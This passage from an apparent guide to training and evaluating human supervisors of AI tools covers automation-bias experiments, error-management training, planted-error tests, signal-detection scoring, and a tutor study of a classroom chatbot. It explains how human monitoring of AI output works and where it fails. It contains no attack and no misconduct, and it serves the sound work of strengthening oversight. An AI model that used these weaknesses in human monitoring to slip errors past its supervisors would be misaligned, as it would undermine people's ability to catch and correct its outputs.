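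Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of the five answered incorrectly. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the flow had been far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A rule such as "always compare the two photographs" can't prevent this error, because a manager can obey the rule and still see what the alert led her to expect.

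| What people experienced | What it helped with | What it left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in training | Checking later diagnoses | Watching the gauges while the aid was silent |
| Missed alarms in training | Noticing the next missed alarm | Following a wrong diagnosis |
| A wrong diagnosis at the start of work | Rejecting another one up to two hours later | Not tested on missed alarms |

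A school that trains its teachers only on bad explanations therefore shouldn't expect them to notice a stuck pupil when no alert appears. Teachers need to practise with both bad explanations and missing alerts.

These results come from small groups of engineering students, and the longest session lasted two hours, whereas complacency at work can build up over months. The students also knew the task. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), a shorter account of the 88-person experiment, reports that only people who passed a test of finding faults by hand could take part. Someone who can't do the job without the machine may benefit less from seeing it fail. The experimenters were mainly interested in missed errors, so their results are weak evidence on whether such practice also makes people reject correct advice.

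### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Many employers offer training closer to a lecture on how AI works and where it goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, ran with 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a more extensive version of this training, a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

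Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Half saw the model's original recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which advice a physician had seen scored the first group's reasoning at 84.9% and the second group's at 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

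Those averages understate how much a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If that group did as well on those three as the first group did, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training is not enough to make a professional safe to rely on as the only check. It does not show that the course was useless, because every physician had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

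In 2026 a second Lahore trial, with 72 such physicians, tested on-screen cues about the model's accuracy and confidence. One advantage of cues over a course is that staff can't forget them before they need them. But a confidence cue can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and staff would still need practice reading it.

### What doctors can tell us about shop staff

Doctors know far more about their task than most supervisors know about comparing faces or reading risk scores. If doctors follow wrong advice, there is little reason to expect a shop manager with an hour's briefing to resist it. Knowledge of the task does help, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct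 ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The same pattern appears in tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made tutoring decisions using AI labels that were sometimes wrong. When shown only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly. A fluent explanation may cancel the advantage of teaching experience.

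The physicians in the Lahore trial worked from written cases and had no patient to question, but frontline staff can gather more information themselves. A teacher can ask a pupil what he meant, and a shop manager can look at the receipt. Training should encourage staff to use such information, as the Allegheny call workers apparently did.

Teaching supervisors simply to distrust AI can also do harm, because they may then ignore a system that helps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field trial in which hundreds of American child-protection workers made real decisions, some of them with access to an algorithm. Access reduced children's later hospital stays for conditions that often accompany maltreatment, without increasing the number of investigations. It also halved the gaps in harm between children of different races, ethnicities, genders and incomes.

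### Teaching where a model errs

The alternative to general distrust is to teach people which cases to doubt. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that writes these lessons. The software uses records of how people decide with and without the AI to find groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing their habits. A language model then describes each group in plain words, and trainees learn the resulting rules before they start work.

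Suppose people follow an AI on 100 night-time photographs and get 70 right, but would have got 85 right on their own. A rule to ignore the AI at night would add 15 correct answers. The software keeps a rule only if the gain is large enough and most cases in the group support the same advice. It can also produce rules telling people to rely on the AI where they needlessly overrule it, which makes it one of the few methods that treat relying on the AI too much and too little alike.

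The lessons made people and AI together 5.2% more accurate at finding traffic lights in blurred pictures taken from a car. On multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons had no effect, and merely displaying a recommendation to use or ignore the AI made results worse. One likely reason is that someone who learns to ignore the AI can look at a picture again but can't look up an exam answer. Stringham and colleagues had the same difficulty with maths problems.

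Trainees may also fail to work out such rules for themselves. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people had to describe in their own words where an AI was weak. Only half did so correctly, and they performed significantly better than the others. A trainer should therefore state the pattern as well as show examples of it.

### Practising with scores that have no right answer

Mozannar's method needs cases with a correct answer, which a caseworker's decisions may not have. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) points out that most research scores people against a "ground truth" that matches both what the AI predicts and what the worker is trying to achieve, but that the two often differ in social work, criminal justice and health care. In Allegheny, for example, the tool's long-term forecast was only one part of the call worker's decision.

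Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose a different goal for training, which they call critical use: learning to weigh a prediction against knowledge unavailable to the AI. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment, with an AI score shown beside each report. With quick, low-stakes practice, they came to disagree with the score in much the same way as experienced call workers. Their written explanations show that they drew on the story in each report, which the AI had no access to.

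Agreement with experienced workers doesn't prove that the novices were right, and their decisions affected no real families. But the result is relevant to a concern De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about call workers who have never done the job without a score. Practicing on a few dozen old cases might give these workers some of the independence that their older colleagues acquired over years.

Those older colleagues can help choose the cases. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a project that involved Allegheny's workers in designing training materials, partly because few other workplaces had used such a tool for so long. A school could do the same on a small scale by asking the two teachers who used the chatbot last year what they wish they had known.

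### Letting trainees make mistakes

Trainers outside AI have studied for decades how to prepare people for problems that nobody can list in advance. In one method, error management training, the trainer explains the basics, sets tasks that are too hard, and encourages trainees to treat each mistake as information, with lines such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The usual alternative is to lead people through the correct steps so that they make as few mistakes as possible.

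Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. It compared people who trained with errors to people who trained in other ways, using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The overall effect was 0.44, so the average person who trained with errors did better than about 67% of those who trained in other ways. The effect was 0.56 on tests after the training and 0.80 on tasks unlike those in the training.

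The benefit may not be visible during training. In an experiment reported in *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people trained to avoid errors did better during the training but worse on new tasks afterwards. A trainer who judges a session by how smoothly it went could easily pick the wrong method.

Most of the early studies taught software skills, and trainees learned from their own mistakes. Noticing a machine's mistake is a different skill, although a supervisor who wrongly clears a bad output in practice has also made a mistake she can learn from. The method also depends on people finding out immediately that they went wrong, so a trainer who shows staff twenty alerts and reveals the answers only at the end is leaving out an important part. In some studies, groups that followed set steps or tried to avoid errors did better than groups trained with this method.

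### Hands-on or lecture

Safety trainers have long disagreed about whether hands-on practice is worth its extra cost. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, pooled 95 studies of 20,991 workers and ranked the courses by how much trainees took part, from lectures, videos and pamphlets up to hands-on practice. According to the summary in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging. They taught people more and did more to reduce accidents and illness, but the results for safe behaviour on the job were mixed.

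Reviews with stricter inclusion criteria reach more cautious conclusions. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomised trials, 22 in total. They gave strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010) found too few good studies to recommend any particular type of course, including hands-on courses.

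The benefit of practice may also depend on how dangerous the work is. Walter's *Hands-On Training Effective in Dangerous Work Environments* quotes Burke, discussing later research, as recommending hands-on training for hazardous jobs and suggesting that cheaper, less interactive courses may suit workers who face little risk. A handout is probably enough to teach staff to read a chatbot's menu, but rehearsing what to do when an alert sends two managers towards the wrong man is worth the extra time.

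*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent analysis, combined 157 studies. On the same kind of scale as Keith and Frese's, the effect of safety training shrank from 1.18 on what people learned to 0.61 on what they did at work and 0.26 on safety itself. The effects were generally weaker when the training was meant to protect outsiders rather than the workers themselves. Supervisors of AI mostly protect outsiders, such as pupils and shoppers, so employers should expect results towards the lower end.

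### Rehearsing rare events

Process plants have the same problem as a school with a reliable chatbot, because their operators may go years without a serious fault. Nuclear plants deal with this by training control-room crews in full-scale simulators, and regulators demanded much more of this training after Three Mile Island. A federal rule also requires American reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years.

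Rehearsal can also become too predictable. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on emergencies that all pilots practise. The pilots did well when an emergency arrived in the way they knew from training. When the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were much more uneven, because their skill depended partly on the familiar form of the drill.

A school can't build a simulator, but it can vary how its drills begin. If the trainer starts every exercise by announcing that the chatbot has gone wrong, teachers practise pressing a button but not noticing the problem. At least one problem should come up unannounced while teachers are doing something else.

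### Speaking up

Many interventions end with one person telling another to stop. A shop assistant may have to tell her manager that the customer he is walking towards isn't the man in the photograph. Airlines and hospitals teach staff set phrases and simple rules for this. Under the "two-challenge rule", for example, a person who gets no proper answer raises the concern a second time and then takes it further.

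The evidence that this training works is uneven. Team training in general makes teams more effective. In a 2009 study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists who learned the two-challenge rule after one simulated operation questioned senior doctors more often in the next. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to do better the second time anyway. Raemer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2016 with 71 practising anaesthetists, about half of whom attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. In a simulation afterwards, those who had attended spoke up no more than the others.

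Rehearsing a sentence takes little effort and may help someone who doesn't know what to say. It won't help much if the assistant expects her manager to resent hearing it, so the manager should attend and practise being contradicted.

### How fast unused skills fade

Supervisors rarely use the skills that matter most for intervening. A teacher may read the chatbot's messages every day and not press Stop Class for a year. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, found that performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, which leaves the average person performing worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, so a teacher's judgment of when to press the button will probably fade before her memory of where it is.

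Resuscitation training gives the best idea of how often to practise, because nurses, like supervisors, need the skill rarely and at short notice. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned nurses to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. When they tested the 167 who completed the trial, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group.

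Annual training, which is usual for compliance courses, leaves most people well short of their best. Most of the difference in performance is between monthly and quarterly training, so moving from a yearly course to a half-yearly one would gain little. Few schools could take teachers out of class every month for chatbot training. A ten-minute exercise in a staff meeting is more realistic, and it may be enough if it includes a real error and teachers actually press the button. No trial has tested monthly training on people who supervise AI.

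### A 90-minute session

The following 90-minute session is for six teachers who will use the fictional Fraction Tutor. That is a normal length for workplace training. When the Institute for Work & Health reviewed safety courses, two-thirds consisted of a single session, typically of two hours or less.

| Minutes | What the teachers do | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Read the one-page sheet. The head teacher promises not to penalise an honest stop and names the colleague who will answer calls. | Judgement |
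| 10–35 | Judge 20 real exchanges between the tutor and pupils, 14 of them fine and 6 faulty. They work out the answer themselves before they see the tutor's reply, and learn after each one whether they were right. | Evidence for meeting real failures and for immediate feedback. Judgement for the numbers and for answering first. |
| 35–50 | Mark a worksheet while four colleagues play pupils on laptops. One "stuck" alert is false, and one pupil is stuck without an alert. | Evidence that missed alerts need their own practice. Judgement that the Berlin result carries over to a classroom. |
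| 50–60 | Discuss three cases on which they disagreed, and what they know about a pupil that the tutor doesn't. | Some evidence, from novices screening child-welfare reports |
| 60–72 | Press Stop Class without warning from the trainer, check every laptop and hand out the paper worksheet. Each teacher takes a turn. | Evidence from safety training, though reviewers disagree about how strong it is |
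| 72–82 | Ring Ms Okafor on extension 214 and describe the problem in one sentence. She suggests carrying on, and they say once more why they stopped. | Mixed evidence |
| 82–90 | Look at their own scores and put the refresher in their diaries. | Evidence that skills fade. Judgement for the date. |

Invented errors tend to be too obvious, so the six faulty exchanges should come from the vendor's transcripts or the school's own records, with the pupils' names removed. At least one of the six should be fluent but wrong. At least two of the good exchanges should look suspicious, such as one in which the tutor withholds an answer as designed.

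The trainer needs to give each teacher two scores: the share of faulty exchanges she caught and the share of good ones she rejected. Suppose a teacher flags nine exchanges, of which five are faulty and four are fine. She has caught five of the six errors, which sounds excellent, but she has also rejected four of the 14 good exchanges, or 29%. At that rate, she would interrupt about 143 of 500 good messages in a week. Telling her this number would probably reduce excessive suspicion more than reminding her to keep an open mind.

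It also helps to tell teachers that the session contains far more errors than the product normally makes. Nearly a third of the exchanges are faulty because teachers would learn little from one error in 700, roughly the rate in the LearnLM trial. Teachers who leave thinking the product fails a third of the time will overrule it far too often.

A shop can keep the same timetable. Staff compare 20 pairs of photographs from past alerts, and most of the pairs should be true matches if most of the store's alerts are. They write down two features of the customer's face before they look at the watchlist picture. In one exercise, the alert should be correct, but the person has already left and a colleague who looks similar is standing near the tills. In the rehearsed stop, the duty manager cancels an alert after a colleague has begun to approach the customer, and the colleague has to turn back. The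 call goes to head office.

Someone who catches few errors, or rejects half of the good outputs, should repeat the exercise with new examples before supervising alone. The first refresher is four weeks later and takes ten minutes. The supervisor reviews five new exchanges, one of them faulty, and presses the button once. After that, a refresher once a term is a reasonable compromise between the frequency supported by the nurses' trial and what a school can manage. If a vendor update changes the errors the tutor makes, the next refresher moves forward to the week of the update and uses the new errors.

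## Checking that supervision works in daily use

A teacher who catches five out of six faulty exchanges in a training session, where she expects errors, may catch fewer in an ordinary lesson, when the chatbot is nearly always right, nobody has told her to look for errors, and she has a class to run. The school therefore has to measure whether she still catches errors during ordinary lessons. The figures that software reports automatically are poor evidence of this.

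### Why override rates and review times mislead

An override rate alone doesn't show whether supervision is working. Suppose a tutor overrides 10 of a chatbot's 1,000 messages, or 1%. If those were the only 10 with errors, her supervision was perfect. If 50 messages had errors, she missed at least 40 of them. If the 10 she overrode were all fine, she caught no errors and did some harm.

A rise in the rate is no easier to interpret, because an update may have made the chatbot worse or a new tutor may prefer his own wording. In the UK classroom trial of Google's tutoring model, 19.5% of tutors' edits adjusted the persona or tone of a message, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Such edits may well have helped pupils, but they are weak evidence of how often the model was wrong.

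Review times are ambiguous too. A maths tutor who approves a message in four seconds may have seen at a glance that it was right, or she may have stopped reading. An extremely short time is useful evidence that a message went unread, since nobody reads 200 words in two seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that the check was effective. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures spent almost a minute on each table and still missed most of the errors that they needed to know the rules to spot.

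Setting targets for override rates and review times makes both figures less reliable as measures of supervision. Supervisors who must override at least 3% of outputs will find something to change, and those with a limit on review time will hurry.

### Four better measures

| Measure | What to calculate | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of the AI's errors that the supervisor corrected or stopped | Planted errors, and a second reader's sample |
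| Needless interventions | The share of correct outputs that the supervisor overruled | A second reader's sample |
| Time to act | The time from the first visible sign of trouble until the harm stops | Logs and drills |
| Outcomes | What happened to pupils, shoppers or suspects | A comparison with less supervision, or none |

The first measure is the hardest to obtain because the missed errors are among the outputs the supervisor left alone. Someone else has to read a random sample of those outputs, preferably without knowing what the supervisor decided.

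In the UK trial, tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's drafts unchanged. Their later review found five factual errors, but it covered only the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, not the 2,691 that pupils received unchanged. A second reader could have checked a random sample of 300 of those unchanged messages. Even if all 300 had been correct, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. At that rate, the 2,691 messages would have contained about 27 errors.

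The slowest interventions matter more than the average time supervisors take to act. If a shop's managers usually cancel a wrong alert within 40 seconds, but one in ten takes five minutes, the customer in the slow case may already have been made to leave the shop.

The same trial measured outcomes much better. It randomly assigned its 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, to receive either a written hint or a chat when they got a question wrong. For each chat, the platform also chose at random between a human tutor and the AI supervised by a tutor.

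| After the help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Google and Eedi ran the trial and have an interest in the products doing well. Still, the results are good evidence that this combination of AI and tutor helped pupils more than written hints did.

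The results don't show how much the tutors' supervision contributed, because the researchers, for obvious safety reasons, didn't let any pupils use the AI without it. A school that wanted to find out could compare two levels of supervision on low-risk work, with tutors approving every message in some classes and only the doubtful ones in others.

### A worked example with 50 planted errors

If a chatbot is wrong once in 100 messages, somebody would have to read about 5,000 messages to find 50 errors, so planting known errors is quicker.

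In this invented example, a tutor approves a chatbot's messages before pupils see them. She reviews 2,000 in a month, and the school has planted errors in 50 of them. She catches 35, or 70%. A colleague also rereads a random sample of the messages without planted errors. The tutor had overruled 10 of the 200 correct messages in the sample, or 5%.

Fifty errors is a small sample, so the tutor's result for the month may be too high or too low by chance. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 56% to 81% for her true detection rate. Another tutor who caught 30 of the 50 might be just as good.

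The two percentages become more informative together. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, called sensitivity, from how ready the person is to intervene. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check an AI system's work. The formulas are:

sensitivity = *z*(errors caught) − *z*(correct outputs overruled)

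leaning = −½ × [*z*(errors caught) + *z*(correct outputs overruled)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0.52 for 70% and −1.64 for 5%. The tutor's sensitivity is therefore 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2, and her leaning is 0.56.

A sensitivity of zero would mean she overruled correct and incorrect messages at the same rate. A positive leaning means she tends to let messages stand. Someone with the same sensitivity and no leaning would catch about 86% of errors but also overrule about 14% of correct messages.

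Two invented colleagues show why both numbers matter:

| | Errors caught | Correct messages overruled | Sensitivity | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tutor | 35 of 50 | 10 of 200 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Second tutor | 35 of 50 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Third tutor | 20 of 50 | 1 of 200 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The second tutor catches as many errors as the first, but only because he distrusts far more messages. To tell good messages from bad ones, he needs help such as examples of the chatbot's typical errors, more time for each message, or the pupil's working shown beside it.

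The third tutor tells good AI output from bad about as well as the first but rarely intervenes. Another lesson in spotting errors would probably help her little. The school should ask whether she fears blame, finds the controls awkward, or has seen so few errors that she no longer expects any.

The first tutor's leaning may not be a fault, because when errors are rare it makes sense to let most doubtful messages stand. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best leaning, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1% of messages are wrong, her leaning is about right when a missed error does 29 times as much harm as a needless override. At 10 times, her review is still worthwhile, but she should intervene less. At 100 times, which might apply when a pupil is in danger, she should intervene more often and accept the extra interruptions.

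These calculations assume, as a simplification, that correct and faulty messages form two bell curves of the same width. They also fail when someone catches every faulty message or none, because *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

### How to plant an error in an AI system's output

Simply asking the AI to make a mistake may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now let the model answer normally and then use code to insert an error.

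Peh and colleagues choose kinds of error that are common in machine-written summaries, such as adding something the source doesn't say or leaving out something important. They also recommend including statements that are true but surprising, because a test made up of obvious errors and obviously good answers rewards suspicion. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind, and so far they have tried its scoring mainly on simulated candidates.

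A school could take its planted errors from real chatbot mistakes in old transcripts. It would need to replace them regularly, because tutors will start to recognise them.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have much more experience with this than schools do. Their screeners look for guns and bombs that almost never appear, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and security officers also tend to miss more when targets are rare.

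Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognise it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. The shift is probably exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

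Many airports use threat image projection so that screeners see threats more often. The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added picture, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

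In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

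But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. A tutor who catches 70% of planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of the chatbot's own errors.

The airport data also show how many planted items it takes to compare people fairly. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. With 50 images per person, reliability was about 0.43. About 100 images were enough to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, as long as screeners missed more than a tenth of the images. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers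 recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

These numbers depend on how much the people differ, so they won't apply exactly to tutors, but they are still a strong reason not to discipline anyone over a score based on 50 planted errors. A school can pool these small samples to use them more safely. If six tutors each see 50 planted errors and together catch 210 of the 300, the group's interval narrows to about 65% to 75%.

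As screeners improved or came to recognise the stored images, nearly everyone's score approached the maximum, which made it harder to tell good screeners from weaker ones. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 would have required 324 images per person, and more than four-fifths of screeners had seen fewer. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate nears 90%.

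Even this large study could not show whether screeners caught threats through skill or simply by rejecting more bags. The system did not record false alarms in a usable way, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons, such as a forgotten bottle of water. An organisation that supervises AI should record the reason for every override from the start.

### Do planted errors make people more alert?

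Planted errors might improve supervision as well as measure it. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners did better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. Planted targets followed by immediate feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. Those who saw only one of the letters planted did not get better at finding the other.

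Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting a target mostly changed where people looked first, and didn't make them examine noticeably more of the display. If tutors respond in the same way, planting arithmetic mistakes would make them check the arithmetic, but wouldn't make them more likely to notice a chatbot wearing out a pupil's patience. This would fit the Berlin training experiments, in which practice with one kind of failure gave little protection against another.

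The numbers may well not carry over, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They chose letters with almost nothing in common, whereas real threats vary a great deal and people may group them into a broader category such as "weapon". In their first experiment, planted displays also made up 50 of the 300 in the blocks that contained them, a much higher proportion than airports use. And while a person can spot a letter by its shape, a tutor has to understand a misleading explanation of fractions before she can see that it is wrong.

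In harder tasks, the benefit may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Adding a second person may therefore be a good alternative for a few grave decisions, though too expensive for thousands of chatbot messages.

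Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target. But Caruso and colleagues found that people were more inclined to answer "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every case. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to stop expecting them. It seems wise to tell a tutor immediately about planted errors, but not to show her a green tick after each of the other 1,950 messages.

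### Protecting people from planted errors

An error planted to test a supervisor must never reach someone it could harm. This is fairly easy to ensure when the supervisor approves every output, because the software can block the planted error whatever she decides and send the AI's original output instead. When she only monitors outputs and steps in if something is wrong, each output has already taken effect by the time she sees it, so a school, for example, should plant errors in a dummy pupil account.

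| Workplace | A safer way to plant an error | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| School | A faulty reply in a dummy pupil's chat | A false explanation sent to a real pupil |
| Online forum | A test post that only moderators can see | Removing a real person's post |
| Shop | A false match for a colleague who has agreed to play the customer | An alert about a real shopper |
| Probation service | A closed case with an altered score | A wrong score in a live case |

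Supervisors should know that the organisation plants errors, roughly how many it plants, and who sees the scores, but not when the errors will appear. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the system was monitoring them. Secret tests would probably catch a few more lapses at first, but staff who discovered the tests would have reason to doubt the promise that honest mistakes carry no penalty.

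Staff also need to treat every problem as real until they learn otherwise. A manager who suspects that a strange alert is only a test may ignore a real one. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who only ever meet planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system planted nothing in it. Airports counter this with covert tests, and a school could occasionally have someone pose as a pupil who gets stuck.

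Planted errors take time away from real cases, and they can only test for problems someone has thought of. They are also of little use for patterns that appear only across hundreds of conversations.

### Eight tutors who reviewed an AI assistant for three months

Supervisors who can catch errors may still lose the motivation to look for them. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course had introduced an AI learning assistant, which its 159 students used weekly to work through exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

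The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave them four questionnaires. The workload was manageable, and the tutors felt free to do the task in their own way, but the sameness of the conversations wore them down. They called the work "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". Several also felt cut off from the students they had become tutors to help. As the term went on, the task came up less often in their meetings.

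The tutors' most persistent complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. For most of the term the corrections changed nothing, because the lecturer sensibly wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it alter what students saw. But the tutors felt ignored, and one said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine the researchers changed the interface. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time they did so. The assistant was now supposed to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints.

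| Change | How it went |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Among the most valued, because tutors could pick more interesting ones |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Also among the most valued, and gave them a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| A revision of the assistant based on their feedback | Welcome, but it happened only once |
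| Messages to students | Some use for correcting specific problems, but students couldn't reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

Almost all the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they still doubted that their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't solve this. Somebody has to act on the corrections and let the tutors see the result.

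Feedback on corrections matters for accuracy as well as morale. A tutor who never learns what happened to hers can't discover that half of them were needless. In terms of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, she may also lose the motivation to do the job properly, even though she still has the knowledge and the controls.

The tutors also had no exact instructions on how the assistant should behave, a problem no interface could fix. They noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback. One tutor might want a fuller hint where another wanted a shorter one. Without an agreed standard, an organisation can't calculate the share of errors its staff catch, because they disagree about what counts as an error. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team, the employer or the vendor must set that standard and take responsibility for it.

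All eight tutors were advanced students in computing-related fields, and some enjoyed learning how language models work. A busy history teacher may enjoy that less, but might find more variety in essays than these tutors found in statistics exercises. The study measured how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks.

The tutors in the UK trial were much more enthusiastic. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, one of them recalled being disappointed when she got a session without the AI's suggestions. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several students at once as the AI's most useful feature. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from the way the AI asked questions.

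One plausible reason for the contrast is that the UK tutors' corrections took effect immediately. A tutor who softened a message could watch the pupil reply to it, while the university tutors read conversations that had already ended. The UK tutors were also experienced teachers, and the AI saved them effort instead of adding a task, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

### A monthly routine

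In the invented school from earlier sections, Ms Okafor could run a check like this every month, with help from one colleague.

1. **Sample cases.** They reread 200 random messages without knowing what the supervisor did with them. At half a minute each, this takes 100 minutes, which they can divide between them. They discuss any message on which they disagree and write down the rule they settle on, so that next month's errors mean the same thing as this month's. They then add the results from planted errors.
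2. **Review every stop.** They ask the supervisor what she saw, what she did, how long it took and what would have made it easier. They ask the same questions whether or not the stop turned out to be necessary. They also look for cases where someone should have stopped the system and didn't.
3. **Report back.** Everyone who reported a problem hears what came of it, even if the answer is that the vendor refused to change anything. A message such as "You told us it misread 2½, and the vendor fixed it on Tuesday" takes a minute to write.
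4. **Tell the vendor about patterns.** Ms Okafor sends the number of cases, the dates, the software version and two or three examples with pupils' names removed. She asks for a reply by a certain date, and adds the error to next month's planted ones to see whether tutors now catch it.
5. **Decide whether to continue.** They compare the figures with minimum standards that the school set before the first month.

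When a teacher supervises thirty laptops and doesn't approve messages, the sample should consist of whole conversations, including some that raised no alert. Otherwise Ms Okafor will never see the stuck pupils whom both the chatbot and the teacher overlooked.

The school shouldn't overreact to one bad month. If it requires tutors to catch at least 80% of a certain kind of error and a tutor catches 35 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate extends to 81%, so she may still meet the standard. If she catches another 35 of 50 the next month, the combined interval is about 60% to 78%, and chance is no longer a good explanation for the shortfall. But for errors that could seriously hurt a pupil, the school should restrict the chatbot after the first worrying result and keep it restricted while investigating.

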